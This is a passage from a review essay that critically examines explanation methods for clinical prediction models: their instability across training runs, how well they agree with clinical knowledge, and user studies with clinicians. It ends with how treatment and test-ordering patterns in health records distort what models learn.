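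An earlier experiment on hospital notes measured the amount of disagreement. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional networks and LSTMs ten times each on several text datasets, including the two MIMIC tasks on diabetes and anaemia. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important items differed between runs. Their measure for comparing two lists A and B of top-ranked words was the Jaccard distance:

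distance = 1 − (words in both lists) / (words in either list)

The measure is strict, since two lists of ten words that share six still have a distance of 1 − 6/14, or 57%. Accuracy varied much less. For diabetes, the LSTMs averaged 87.7% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, although their attention was among the least consistent in the study. Gradients also varied between runs in much the same way, as did LIME on the two non-medical datasets where the researchers tried it.

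Madhyastha and Jain reduced the disagreement by averaging the network's weights during training. Their procedure keeps a running average over every update and replaces the weights with it at the end of each pass through the data. In one comparison, this cut the divergence between attention distributions by about 60%. On the diabetes task, the convolutional network's accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while the LSTM's did not fall.

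More consistent training makes an explanation easier to reproduce but no more informative about patients. If every run in the kidney example started with weights of zero, all of them would end with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The explanations would then agree, although nothing in the records supports an equal split over 0.7 and 0.3.

Some models give similar explanations after retraining. *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) reports this for two models of how immune cells recognise their targets, each trained three times. In contrast, *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select variables from molecular data on coral, and the selections from different runs overlapped no more than random ones would. Their stability index was 0.00 to 0.06, where 1 means identical selections. A t-test scored 1.00,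 but only because it has no random start and so selects the same variables every time. Thirteen samples are far fewer than any hospital dataset has, so the result is mainly a reason to distrust saliency maps from very small studies.

### One model, several explanations

Explanations can also differ for a single trained model. KernelSHAP and LIME run the model on a random sample of altered records, so two runs of the same method on the same patient can give different results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this disagreement from the disagreement caused by retraining by changing one random seed at a time. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement on two smaller datasets, one of them about diabetes, while rerunning the explanation method caused more on two larger ones. More data may therefore make the model more consistent without making its explanations more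 consistent.

Running the method on more altered records reduces the sampling noise but takes longer. In their MIMIC-IV benchmark, Fan and colleagues gave LIME only 200 altered records per prediction. If a patient's record has several hundred inputs, LIME's linear formula has more coefficients than data points, and the scores depend partly on which altered records the sampler drew. This may have contributed to LIME's poor results in the benchmark.

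Methods without random sampling also disagree. Occlusion and gradients ranked inputs very differently in the kidney injury model of Mincu and colleagues, and attention and gradients often disagreed in the LSTMs that Jain and colleagues trained on clinical notes. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things. But that does not justify doing worse than random scores at finding the inputs a model depends on, as LIME and DeepLIFT sometimes did in the MIMIC-IV benchmark.

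A research team therefore has to choose a method, and the choice can determine the finding. The immune-cell researchers found that two methods could explain the same model differently, and they mainly used whichever they considered most reliable for each model. This is reasonable if a team tests the methods for faithfulness and chooses one before looking at the medical content of the maps, because a team that looks first can keep the method whose map best fits its expectations.

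### Maps five minutes apart

Many hospital models update their predictions throughout a stay, so a clinician could see a new explanation every few minutes. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 explanation methods to such a model. They used HiRID, a Swiss database of intensive care records, with 231 variables and 2,016 five-minute steps for each seven-day stay. The model, a transformer with an AUROC of 0.972, predicts at each step whether circulatory failure will begin within 12 hours. They define circulatory failure as a lactate level above 2 mmol/L with either a mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that acts on the blood vessels.

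Nine of the 14 methods produce a separate map for each prediction. Yadav and Subbian compared maps from two consecutive time steps, five minutes apart, for each of two patients. They used steps 199 and 200 for patient A, between 16 and 17 hours into the stay, and steps 1,099 and 1,100 for patient B. Both patients' maps changed markedly, although each patient was already in circulatory failure and their condition had probably changed little. Yadav and Subbian conclude that such maps hide lasting patterns of disease.

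There is little evidence for this. Yadav and Subbian judged the maps of only two patients by eye, and chose patients with complete seven-day records and more than one period of failure. They also explained predictions made during failure, although they describe the task as covering only patients who are not already in failure. The model may never have learned what to predict at those time steps, which could make its output there erratic.

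The comparison is also difficult because the gradient and SHAP methods gave most of the attribution to the current step. If one map highlights the blood pressure at step 199 and the next highlights it at step 200, they look different side by side, but both attribute the risk to the current blood pressure. A fairer test would align the maps by the time between each reading and the prediction, then calculate a correlation over many patients. It would also need to measure how much the prediction had changed.

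Yadav and Subbian are right that these maps are hard to use even if they are accurate. A stay with 2,016 predictions has a separate map for each one, and there is no agreed way to combine them. Averaging the maps would blur a sudden deterioration, and a gradual one would be hidden if only the latest map were shown.

### How a map could include readings from the future

Yadav and Subbian report that some maps assigned importance to readings taken after the prediction. These maps came from occlusion and two related methods, which delete or shuffle one cell at a time. They call this a violation of clinical causality. But they also say that a mask in the model's attention layers prevents it from using later readings. If so, changing the reading at step 200 cannot alter the prediction at step 199, so that reading's occlusion score and gradient for that prediction must both be exactly zero.

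Several errors could produce a score above zero:

- **Wide windows:** occlusion often replaces a block of neighbouring steps at once. If the block runs from step 195 to step 206, the prediction at step 199 may change because of the first five steps, but the method can spread the credit over all twelve.
- **A leak in the model:** this transformer groups consecutive steps into segments before applying attention. A mask that blocks later segments may not block later steps within the same segment.
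- **Random variation:** if the software leaves on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, the output changes a little on every run. Every cell would then get a small random score, including those in the future.

Wide windows cannot explain the result for methods that alter one cell at a time. Random variation fits the researchers' remark that some of these maps resemble Gaussian noise, but they do not establish the cause. To narrow it down, someone could change only the readings after step 199, with dropout off, and check whether the prediction at step 199 changes. If it does, the model is using later readings, and its high AUROC becomes suspect. Otherwise, the fault lies in how the researchers computed or displayed the maps.

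### The case for learned masks

Yadav and Subbian recommend Dynamask and ExtremalMask as a remedy. Both methods learn what part of a record is enough to preserve the predictions. For both patients, the masks varied less from step to step than the other maps, and the mask values rose before failure began. The researchers take this rise as a sign that masks can capture early trends.

This comparison favours the masks because each mask covers the whole stay, so there are no separate maps for steps 199 and 200 that could disagree. Dynamask also penalises jumps over time, as Yeo and colleagues note, so its smoothness is a poor reason to prefer it. ExtremalMask has no such penalty, which makes its smooth result more interesting, but two patients cannot show whether that result is typical.

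The rise before failure is also ambiguous. A reading at step 150 can affect every prediction from then on, so a mask that has to preserve all of these predictions may keep the reading because it affects the one at step 199. A high mask value before the onset of failure therefore does not show that the model detected the danger at the time.

FIT did badly by the same standard because its scores jumped between time steps. But FIT measures how much the newest readings shift the latest prediction, so its scores should jump when those readings change the prediction suddenly. Smooth maps are plausible because they match what doctors expect of a patient's physiology, but the study does not include the separate test needed to show whether they are faithful to the model.

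Masks have had mixed results in other tests. *ShapeX* (2025) compares methods on heart recordings, using a convolutional network as the model. Dynamask had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.46, slightly below Integrated Gradients at 0.49. Its precision was higher (0.72 against 0.54), but its recall was much lower (0.13 against 0.53). The parts of the recordings it marked were usually important, but it missed most of the important parts.

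Later work by the same researchers also complicates their recommendation. In *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) object that ordinary masks ignore uncertainty about which readings matter. They estimate this uncertainty by computing the mask repeatedly with dropout on, so the masks vary from one sample to the next. They then add training terms that push the masks to agree. A user would need to know how much the masks varied before they added those terms, since that variation is the uncertainty they wanted to measure.

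### Attention compared with conventional statistics

Yadav and Subbian's 1,000 LSTMs varied in their weights for single patients, which leaves open whether averages over many patients are more stable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this on simpler data in a Korean study, *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*. They used a national health survey of 33,065 people to identify who had diabetes. The survey has one set of answers and measurements per person, with no sequence over time. They included fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, to see whether it would receive a high attention weight.

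The researchers built four attention models, two with one attention layer and two with 20. One model of each kind drew its attention values from a normal distribution to represent uncertainty in them. They trained each model ten times, on overlapping parts of the data. For each run, they averaged the attention on each variable across people, then correlated these averages between every pair of runs.

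| Model | AUROC | Average correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.948 | 0.01 |
| 20 attention layers | 0.968 | 0.10 |
| One layer, with uncertainty | 0.965 | 0.99 |
| 20 layers, with uncertainty | 0.976 | 0.66 |

The two ordinary models were accurate, but their attention weights, even averaged over thousands of people, were almost unrelated from one run to the next. The kidney example shows how this can happen. Run A gives creatinine a weight of 0.7 for every patient, so the average stays at 0.7 no matter how many patients are included.

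The models with uncertainty were far more consistent, but Kim and colleagues trace this to a training term that pulls the attention values towards small, similar numbers. Both models spread their attention almost evenly, scoring about 0.01 on a concentration index where equal attention to all 127 variables would score 0.008. Much of their consistency therefore seems to come from the training term, as with Dynamask's smoothness.

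None of the four models ranked glucose among its top six variables. Both models with uncertainty ranked the amount of walking first, and the one with 20 layers also had home ownership in its top six. The ordinary model with 20 layers had receipt of a living allowance in its top six. Age ranked first, glucose second and HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) third by conventional effect size, which compares people with and without diabetes on one variable at a time. A regression across the variables showed no association between attention and effect size.

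Part of this mismatch may come from the study's design. Kim and colleagues scaled recorded values between 0 and 1 but entered every missing value as 99,999. Their models multiply each input by its attention weight and add the results, so a weight of 0.01 on a missing value would add about 1,000 to the sum. A network could avoid this by keeping its attention on incomplete variables close to zero, even if those variables were useful. Only six variables had no missing values, and the researchers acknowledge that their encoding is not robust.

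The conventional ranking is also an imperfect standard. Two of its top six variables were survey weights, which correct for how the survey sampled households and have little to do with health. Each effect size also ignores the other variables, whereas a network can get the same information from several related variables. The low agreement therefore shows that a reader could not have used attention to recover the best-known associations with diabetes, even from very accurate models, but it does not prove that attention misdescribed the models.

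Kim and colleagues suggest that attention may be suitable for reaffirming earlier findings. But if researchers accept attention only where it matches what they already know, the match adds very little evidence.

### What an average can still claim

Defenders of explanations can reply that general patterns may be reliable even though nobody should expect a single map from a single model to be stable. Researchers often draw their medical conclusions from such patterns. *Development of Attention-based Prediction Models for All-cause Mortality*, for example, averaged attention over older adults in Spain and reported that the variables contributing most to predictions of death within a year mostly reflected frailty, such as falls, and critical conditions such as heart disease, which staff monitor with electrocardiograms.

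Most of the evidence for the reply comes from data other than patient records. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps for images vary between training runs. It then correlates different models' rankings of image regions over a whole dataset, and finds that these correlations remain stable when the models are retrained. The Korean result shows that averages over people are not always stable, so each study has to retrain its models to check its own averages.

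Averaging attributions over retrained models reduces this variation more directly. If the attribution to one reading varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the average over n runs has a standard error of s/√n. With s = 0.3, that is about 0.09 for ten runs and 0.009 for a thousand. In the kidney example, if the starting weights are equally likely to favour either variable, the patient's average attributions approach 1 for both creatinine and urea.

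An average explanation map can be stable without being informative, because averaging a thousand random maps would also give nearly the same flat map every time. Researchers therefore need to compare the average with one from random scores and report how much the individual runs varied. If some runs rely on creatinine and others on urea, that variation is useful because it shows that the records do not determine which one a model uses.

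The average attribution over runs describes what this kind of network tends to learn from these records, but it does not explain an alert from run A, the model a hospital may be using, which relies mostly on creatinine. The hospital could instead act on the average score of all the models. By the linearity axiom, the average of the models' Integrated Gradients attributions, computed with a shared baseline, is exactly the attribution for that average score. The explanation and the prediction would then come from the same system, but the hospital would have to run and explain many networks.

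An easier option is to make a broader claim. Creatinine and urea together contribute 2 to the patient's score in both runs, although their separate shares differ. In this example, an explanation that attributes the risk to poor kidney function would stay the same after retraining, but one that attributes it to creatinine alone would not. Researchers would have to choose such groups of variables before looking at the attributions, because almost any set of unstable scores contains some combination that happens to agree across runs.

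## Do explanations match clinical reasoning, and do they help clinicians?

A doctor would also recognise "poor kidney function" as a reason for concern more readily than a score for creatinine alone. But clinicians want more from an explanation than familiar terms. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for cardiac arrest in a patient who had not worried them, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a high urgency score for a patient who looked well.

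### What clinicians ask for

The clinicians wanted to know which variables had led to the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two conflicted. Those in intensive care also wanted to see what change in the patient had prompted the prediction. Many regarded the model's certainty as part of the explanation. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that an explanation should help with the next step, such as checking on the patient, ordering a test or choosing a treatment.

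A heat map of the invented patient at hour 21 would meet few of these wishes.

| What clinicians want to know | What the heat map might show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What has changed | High scores for pressures of 82 and 85 | The drop from 109 at hour 8 |
| How certain the model is | Nothing | Whether the model is reliable for patients like this one |
| Something they don't already know | A high score for noradrenaline | Staff have just started the drug themselves |
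| What to do next | Nothing | Whether to repeat the pH test, give fluid or look for bleeding |

The method of Hardt and colleagues, which compares patients with their own earlier state, would help with the first row. No attribution can provide all the information needed for the last row, because choosing a treatment requires knowing what it would do.

The explanations clinicians want can also conflict with faithfulness to the model. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that highlighting age is not useful if staff would act the same way whatever the patient's age. A bedside display might therefore omit age even if the model relied on it heavily, but someone checking the model for faults would need to see it.

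The interview sample was small and unusual. Most participants already knew about machine learning in medicine, and all were discussing imagined tools. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) turn the findings into requirements for developers, such as showing a six-hour decline in consciousness instead of a single low score. They add that only studies with users can show whether such a display is useful.

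All ten clinicians wanted the model's important variables to fit evidence-based practice. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a similar tension in another project, where developers cared most about interpreting the model, while clinicians wanted clinically plausible explanations. To measure plausibility, researchers must first decide which explanations count as correct.

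### Agreement with the alarm that followed

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) used an Australian hospital's alarm system as the source of correct answers in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* ("XAI" means explainable AI). Their models predicted whether adults on the hospital's wards would have a "red flag" alert within eight hours, using age, sex, length of stay, vital signs, and summaries of the vital signs such as minimums and slopes.

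Brankovic and colleagues counted an explanation as a match if its top-ranked input was the vital sign that set off the first alert, or a summary of that sign. If oxygen saturation set off the alert, for example, either oxygen saturation or a summary such as its minimum had to rank first. They checked only alerts that the model had correctly predicted. They tested boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a neural network that takes the summaries as input and is not a sequence model. The explanations came from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes a prediction backwards through a network.

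| Model and method | Administrative variable ranked first | Match, all alerts | Match when a vital sign ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 37% | 48% | about 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 13% | 69% | about 79% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor | 2.7% | 73% | about 75% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and agrees with the 75% to 80% that the researchers report. Most of the difference between the methods therefore comes from how often they ranked an administrative variable first, mainly length of stay. Length of stay cannot trigger an alert, so ranking it first always counts as a mismatch. But if the trees did rely on it, SHAP was right to rank it first, and the low match rate is due to the model, not the explanation.

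A match also doesn't show that SHAP identified what made the patient ill, although the researchers call the triggers "true causes". Pneumonia can lower a patient's oxygen saturation and raise both breathing rate and heart rate, and the alert records only which of these crossed its limit first. The vital sign closest to its limit will often be the next to cross it, so a simple rule that named that vital sign might match the triggers as often as SHAP does. Without that comparison, the match rates are hard to judge.

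Testing explanations only on correct predictions leaves out the cases where a clinician most needs help. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the main inputs behind correct predictions with those behind incorrect ones, and warns that the two sets may overlap. If explanations highlight low oxygen saturation as often for false alarms as for true ones, that highlight cannot help clinicians tell them apart.

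In a follow-up, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (2024), Brankovic and colleagues put the match rate at 0.47 to 0.8. They conclude that explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment but could help developers find faults in a model. Sceptics such as Ghassemi and colleagues hold a similar position.

### Agreement with a list of risk factors

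Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*, compared boosted trees with LSTMs that had an attention layer. They first created artificial histories of up to 30 events from 45 event types, of which 20 raised the risk of a bad outcome, 10 lowered it and 15 had no effect. In one dataset only the presence of events mattered, and in the other recent events counted more.

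They then used American Medicare claims to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The LSTM had an AUROC of 0.923 and the trees 0.918. Nobody knows the full right answer for real patients, so the researchers used a list of risk factors from the literature and clinicians as a reference instead.

For a patient with N correct events, the score was the fraction of those events ranked in the top N. The table shows the average across patients.

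| Model and method | Artificial, timing irrelevant | Artificial, recent events count more | Medicare claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 0.79 | 0.723 | 0.45 |
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.993 | 0.805 | 0.305 |
| LSTM, layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.993 | 0.818 | 0.264 |
| LSTM, dot-product attention | 0.178 | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.85 | 0.526 | – |

Cheong and colleagues conclude that LSTMs with SHAP or relevance propagation give better explanations than boosted trees. The scores do not support this, because the two models were judged against different right answers. For the trees, the right answer was all 30 event types that affected risk, including those the patient never had. Picking 30 of the 45 types at random would score 0.67 on average, so the trees' score of 0.723 is poor. For the LSTM, the right answer was at most three events from the patient's own history,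 which are much harder to find by chance.

Comparing the methods for the LSTM is fairer, since they are all scored against the same correct answers. Dot-product attention, the simplest kind, did far worse than SHAP, even though the LSTM predicted well. Self-attention did much better, but its score fell sharply when timing mattered.

The Medicare results are weaker than they look. Almost half of the roughly 1,000 event codes were on the list of risk factors, so choosing codes at random would score almost 0.5, compared with 0.45 for the trees. When the researchers averaged importance over patients, 12 of the LSTM's top 30 codes were on the list, which is also no better than chance. This second comparison is rough because the researchers kept even rare risk factors, and rare codes seldom rank highly in an average.

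One of the LSTM's top codes was for a laboratory test that detects infectious agents. The test was not on the list, but doctors order it when they already suspect an infection, so its code can help a model predict infection accurately. Scoring the code as a mistake confuses predictors of infection with its causes.

### What agreement with experts can show

When an explanation matches expert judgment, the model may have learned sound medicine, or the explanation method may just highlight variables that doctors always consider important. Even an untrained network's explanation can convincingly highlight an abnormal lactate reading.

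Suppose explanations of a medically sound model match a doctor's top choice for 80% of patients, and explanations of an untrained model match it for 60%. If the two models seemed equally likely beforehand, one match raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If the untrained model matched for just 10% of patients, one match would raise it to 89%. A high match rate is therefore informative only if an untrained model would score much lower.

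Agreement is also stronger evidence if experts give their own view before they see the explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* describes a sepsis study in which physicians ranked the key features before seeing LIME's ranking. Overall, 78% were satisfied, but inconsistencies in LIME limited their trust. A match on direction and timing is better evidence than a match on the variable alone. Almost any explanation of an intensive care death will include blood pressure, but few would include a drop at hour 20 that raised the risk.

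Agreement is no evidence at all if researchers have built it into the explanation. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, came close to doing this with a model that recommends insulin doses. Their explanation method extends Shapley values to pairs of inputs and chooses its scores α by minimising

misfit to the model's outputs + Σₖ λₖ × Constraintₖ(α)

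Each constraint encodes a piece of medical knowledge, and λₖ sets how strongly it applies. Three experts reviewed the explanations, and the team revised the constraints until the experts agreed that the explanations fitted medical common sense. The published method applies these constraints to the explanation and leaves the dosing model unchanged. If the model responded to high blood sugar in a medically absurd way, a strong constraint could hide this from the clinician. Another constraint concerns missing entries, which a model may well use because gaps in a record are informative.

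He and colleagues report that the final explanations aligned strongly with experts' own, as one would expect from the procedure. Cheong and colleagues similarly suggest considering both agreement with the known answer and predictive performance when deciding when to stop training, since their boosted trees agreed best after 11 rounds but predicted best after 19. Considering agreement favours models that have found the truth when the data are artificial, but if the standard is a list of accepted risk factors, it favours models that repeat the list.

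Requiring explanations to agree with experts would also rule out new findings, since experts cannot list a risk factor that nobody knows about. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* quotes Stenwig and colleagues, who found that the effects of individual features in intensive care mortality models did not fit common medical theory in multiple cases. The review presents this as a limitation of explanation methods, but the models could have learned a hospital's treatment habits, an error in its records or, in rare cases, something that medical theory has missed. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate its cause.

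### Clinicians working with a biased model

Even an explanation that exposes a fault in a model is useful only if clinicians act on it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The medical news site MDedge reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each clinician reviewed nine written cases and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI model analysed chest X-rays, and its explanations highlighted parts of the image.

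*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. That gain includes the benefit of the predictions, so it does not show how much the explanations added. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell 11.3 points below baseline, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

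The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This exposed the bias and gave clinicians the information they needed to distrust the model, but their accuracy did not recover.

This result may apply only partly to patient records, because their entries have clearer meanings than parts of an image. In a list of reasons for a risk score, "religious visit" would stand out more than a patch of bone does in an X-ray.

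Many faults in sequence models would be harder to notice, however. If a model relied on the flag showing that staff had measured pH, a display that combined the flag with the value would show "pH 7.27", which looks like a sound reason. The X-ray explanations contained a visible warning and still failed to protect users, so an explanation that makes a fault look like sound clinical reasoning is unlikely to do better. Clinicians' tendency to follow a wrong prediction probably carries over to sequence models, but intensive care also involves repeated alarms and little time, which nine written cases do not reproduce. Repeating the experiment with a biased deterioration score would directly test whether the tendency carries over.

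Other imaging experiments tested whether explanations add to the benefit of an already helpful model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by contrast, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7%. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Explanations can help some specialists, but neither experiment shows that they help a clinician reject bad advice.

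The insulin study suggests that clinicians' experience matters too. With He and colleagues' system, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups reported more confidence, so the senior clinicians showed what critics of explanations fear, a rise in confidence with almost no gain in accuracy.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

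Research on mortality scores has measured clinicians' opinions more than their decisions. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed 32 American clinicians, of whom 78% were nurses or nurse practitioners and only 9% were doctors. A language model trained on MIMIC-III admission notes predicted death in hospital, and each participant saw one example of each of four kinds of explanation.

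| Explanation | What it showed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Three reasons for and three against the prediction, from GPT-4 | First choice of 15 participants |
| LIME | Words that pushed the prediction either way | First choice of 12 |
| Similar patients | Three past patients with the predicted outcome | Least preferred for clinical use, but more participants said it increased trust than said so of LIME or attention |
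| Attention | The 30% of words with the highest weights | First choice of none |

The attention maps often highlighted words such as "of" and "with", and 21 participants complained that the highlights had little to do with the outcome. This is good evidence that raw attention is a poor display for clinicians. The maps may still have described the model accurately, if it gathered information at those positions.

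The popular written reasons have the opposite problem. They describe what in the patient's note could support a prediction, which may be useful to a clinician, but they don't explain why the model made it. GPT-4 wrote them from the note and the predicted outcome, without access to the model's workings. If the model had predicted survival for a dying patient, GPT-4 would still have had to find three reasons for survival. Hou and Wang also reviewed the examples beforehand to exclude obviously wrong or irrelevant content, so participants did not see how each method fails.

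One participant said that highlights save time and that written reasons would be better when there was more time. Others asked for confidence levels, as the clinicians in Toronto had.

### When the predicting model writes its own reasons

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, try to close the gap between text and prediction by having one language model produce both. The model reads a patient's measurements as text, then writes one set of reasons for survival and another for death. Immediately afterwards it outputs a single token, 0 for survival or 1 for death. The risk score comes from the model's internal scores ℓ for these two tokens:

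risk = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₀) + exp(ℓ₁))

Jang and colleagues adopted this format because ordinary step-by-step reasoning made the risk scores too extreme. Models often wrote a verdict such as "likely to die" just before answering, which pushed the probability towards 0 or 1. For one large model, the lowest confidence among 3,228 patients was 0.9998, so its scores could hardly rank patients by risk. TRIAGE avoids stating a verdict before the score. It predicted deaths about as well as specialised sequence models.

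Two clinicians then rated explanations for 30 intensive care stays, 20 of survivors and 10 of patients who died. They scored four explanations of each stay from 1 to 5. The last column shows how well the model behind each explanation predicted death on the full dataset, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Source of the explanation | Medical correctness | Helpfulness | Prediction of death |
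|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients scores for STraTS, as text | 3.43 | 2.48 | 0.574 |
| GPT-5.1, without special training | 4.60 | 4.73 | 0.493 |
| Version of TRIAGE that argues for one outcome | 4.32 | 3.93 | 0.431 |
| TRIAGE | 4.35 | 4.55 | 0.590 |

The clinicians gave their highest ratings to GPT-5.1, which predicted much worse than TRIAGE or STraTS. They rated the one-sided version almost as correct as TRIAGE, although it predicted worst of all. Like clinicians' ratings of learned concepts, these ratings show whether the text makes medical sense, but a hospital could not have used them to find the best model.

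The ratings of correctness are also unreliable. Agreement between the two clinicians was 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect, partly because one gave the top score to 87.5% of the explanations. Agreement on helpfulness was higher, at 0.61. One clinician strongly and clearly preferred two-sided reasons (by 0.93 points), but the other's preference was small and not statistically significant (0.30). Seeing the evidence against a prediction probably helps a doctor question it, but 30 cases and two raters are too few to establish this.

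The low ratings for Integrated Gradients are weak evidence about its faithfulness, because the clinicians were comparing a list of scores explaining STraTS with fluent prose explaining a different model, TRIAGE. In one case, Integrated Gradients indicated that STraTS had treated full consciousness as a bad sign and low bicarbonate, a possible sign of excess acid in the blood, as a good one. TRIAGE's text interpreted both in the usual way, which Jang and colleagues count in its favour. But if STraTS did respond that way, the strange explanation was accurate, and a hospital would want to know about this behaviour before using the model.

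Jang and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. For 1,000 patients, they erased measurements that TRIAGE's text had cited in support of its prediction and ran the model again. The more they erased, the less the new predictions agreed with the originals, whereas erasing the same number of random measurements changed little. The text therefore cites measurements that affect the prediction.

This does not show that the text describes how the model reached its score. Clinicians consider the cited measurements important, so erasing them would probably affect any competent model's predictions, even if that model had no part in writing the text. A stricter test would check whether the erasures affect TRIAGE more than they affect STraTS. Another would change the written reasons while leaving the measurements alone, to see whether the predicted risk changes too.

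Fluent text can also describe data that do not exist. Jang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to look for severe errors of this kind and found them in 1.3% of 1,000 explanations. One explanation described a patient's troponin, a marker of heart damage, as not elevated, when nobody had measured it. A clinician who trusted that sentence might decide the test was unnecessary.

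## Does a true account of the model say anything true of patients?

An explanation with none of the faults described so far can still be wrong about patients. It names the inputs that the model used and stays the same when researchers retrain the model, but the model learned from people whom doctors and nurses were testing and treating. Staff decisions affect both what a record contains and what happens to the patient afterwards.

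### When treatment hides a risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned this too. They knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from a network, but they had no way to find other effects like it, so they chose logistic regression.

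Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. The model adds up separate risk curves for 46 variables and a few pairs of variables. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression. Because the model consists of these curves, they are perfectly faithful explanations of it, yet the asthma curve again lowered the predicted risk, as did those for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with the latter two conditions also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it.

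Suppose 20% of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care and 6% under intensive care, and 90% of them receive intensive care. Their overall death rate is then 7.4%. If 11% of other patients die, a negative attribution for asthma correctly describes both the model and the association between asthma and lower mortality. But if a hospital used the low risk score to send patients with asthma home, their death rate could rise towards 20%.

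None of these models takes a sequence as input, but the fault comes from the records, so a sequence model would learn it too. The treatment that lowers the death rate starts after admission, so a model that predicts at admission cannot use it as an input. A model that updates its prediction during the stay could detect that intensive care had begun, but it would have to separate the benefit of that care from the effect of the severe illness that usually leads to it.

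The fault is also harder to remove from a sequence model. A developer can delete one asthma variable from a table of 46 variables. In a record covering several years, inhaler prescriptions and visits to a lung clinic contain much the same information, and a network could use them instead. Caruana and colleagues could repair their own model by setting the asthma effect to zero or making it positive. That might make the model safer, but the new effect would reflect what doctors already believed, so nobody could cite it as evidence about asthma.

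### When the record shows what staff suspected

A test result enters the record only if someone orders the test. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined whether the order itself was associated with survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, having the test at all was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Tested patients usually did worse, but they did better for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups.

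The timing of an order can outweigh its result, as the white blood cell count shows.

| Result | When staff did the test | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the last count | 95.3% |

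Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 am, or twice in one day, unless a patient worries them. Agniel and colleagues found that a test's timing predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests for which either improved predictions. Timing is linked to survival partly because most people tested at night are already in hospital, but the clinical setting did not explain all of the link. The researchers deliberately used simple models of one type of test at a time, so timing may contribute less to the predictions of a network that reads the whole record, although such a network also has much more timing information available.

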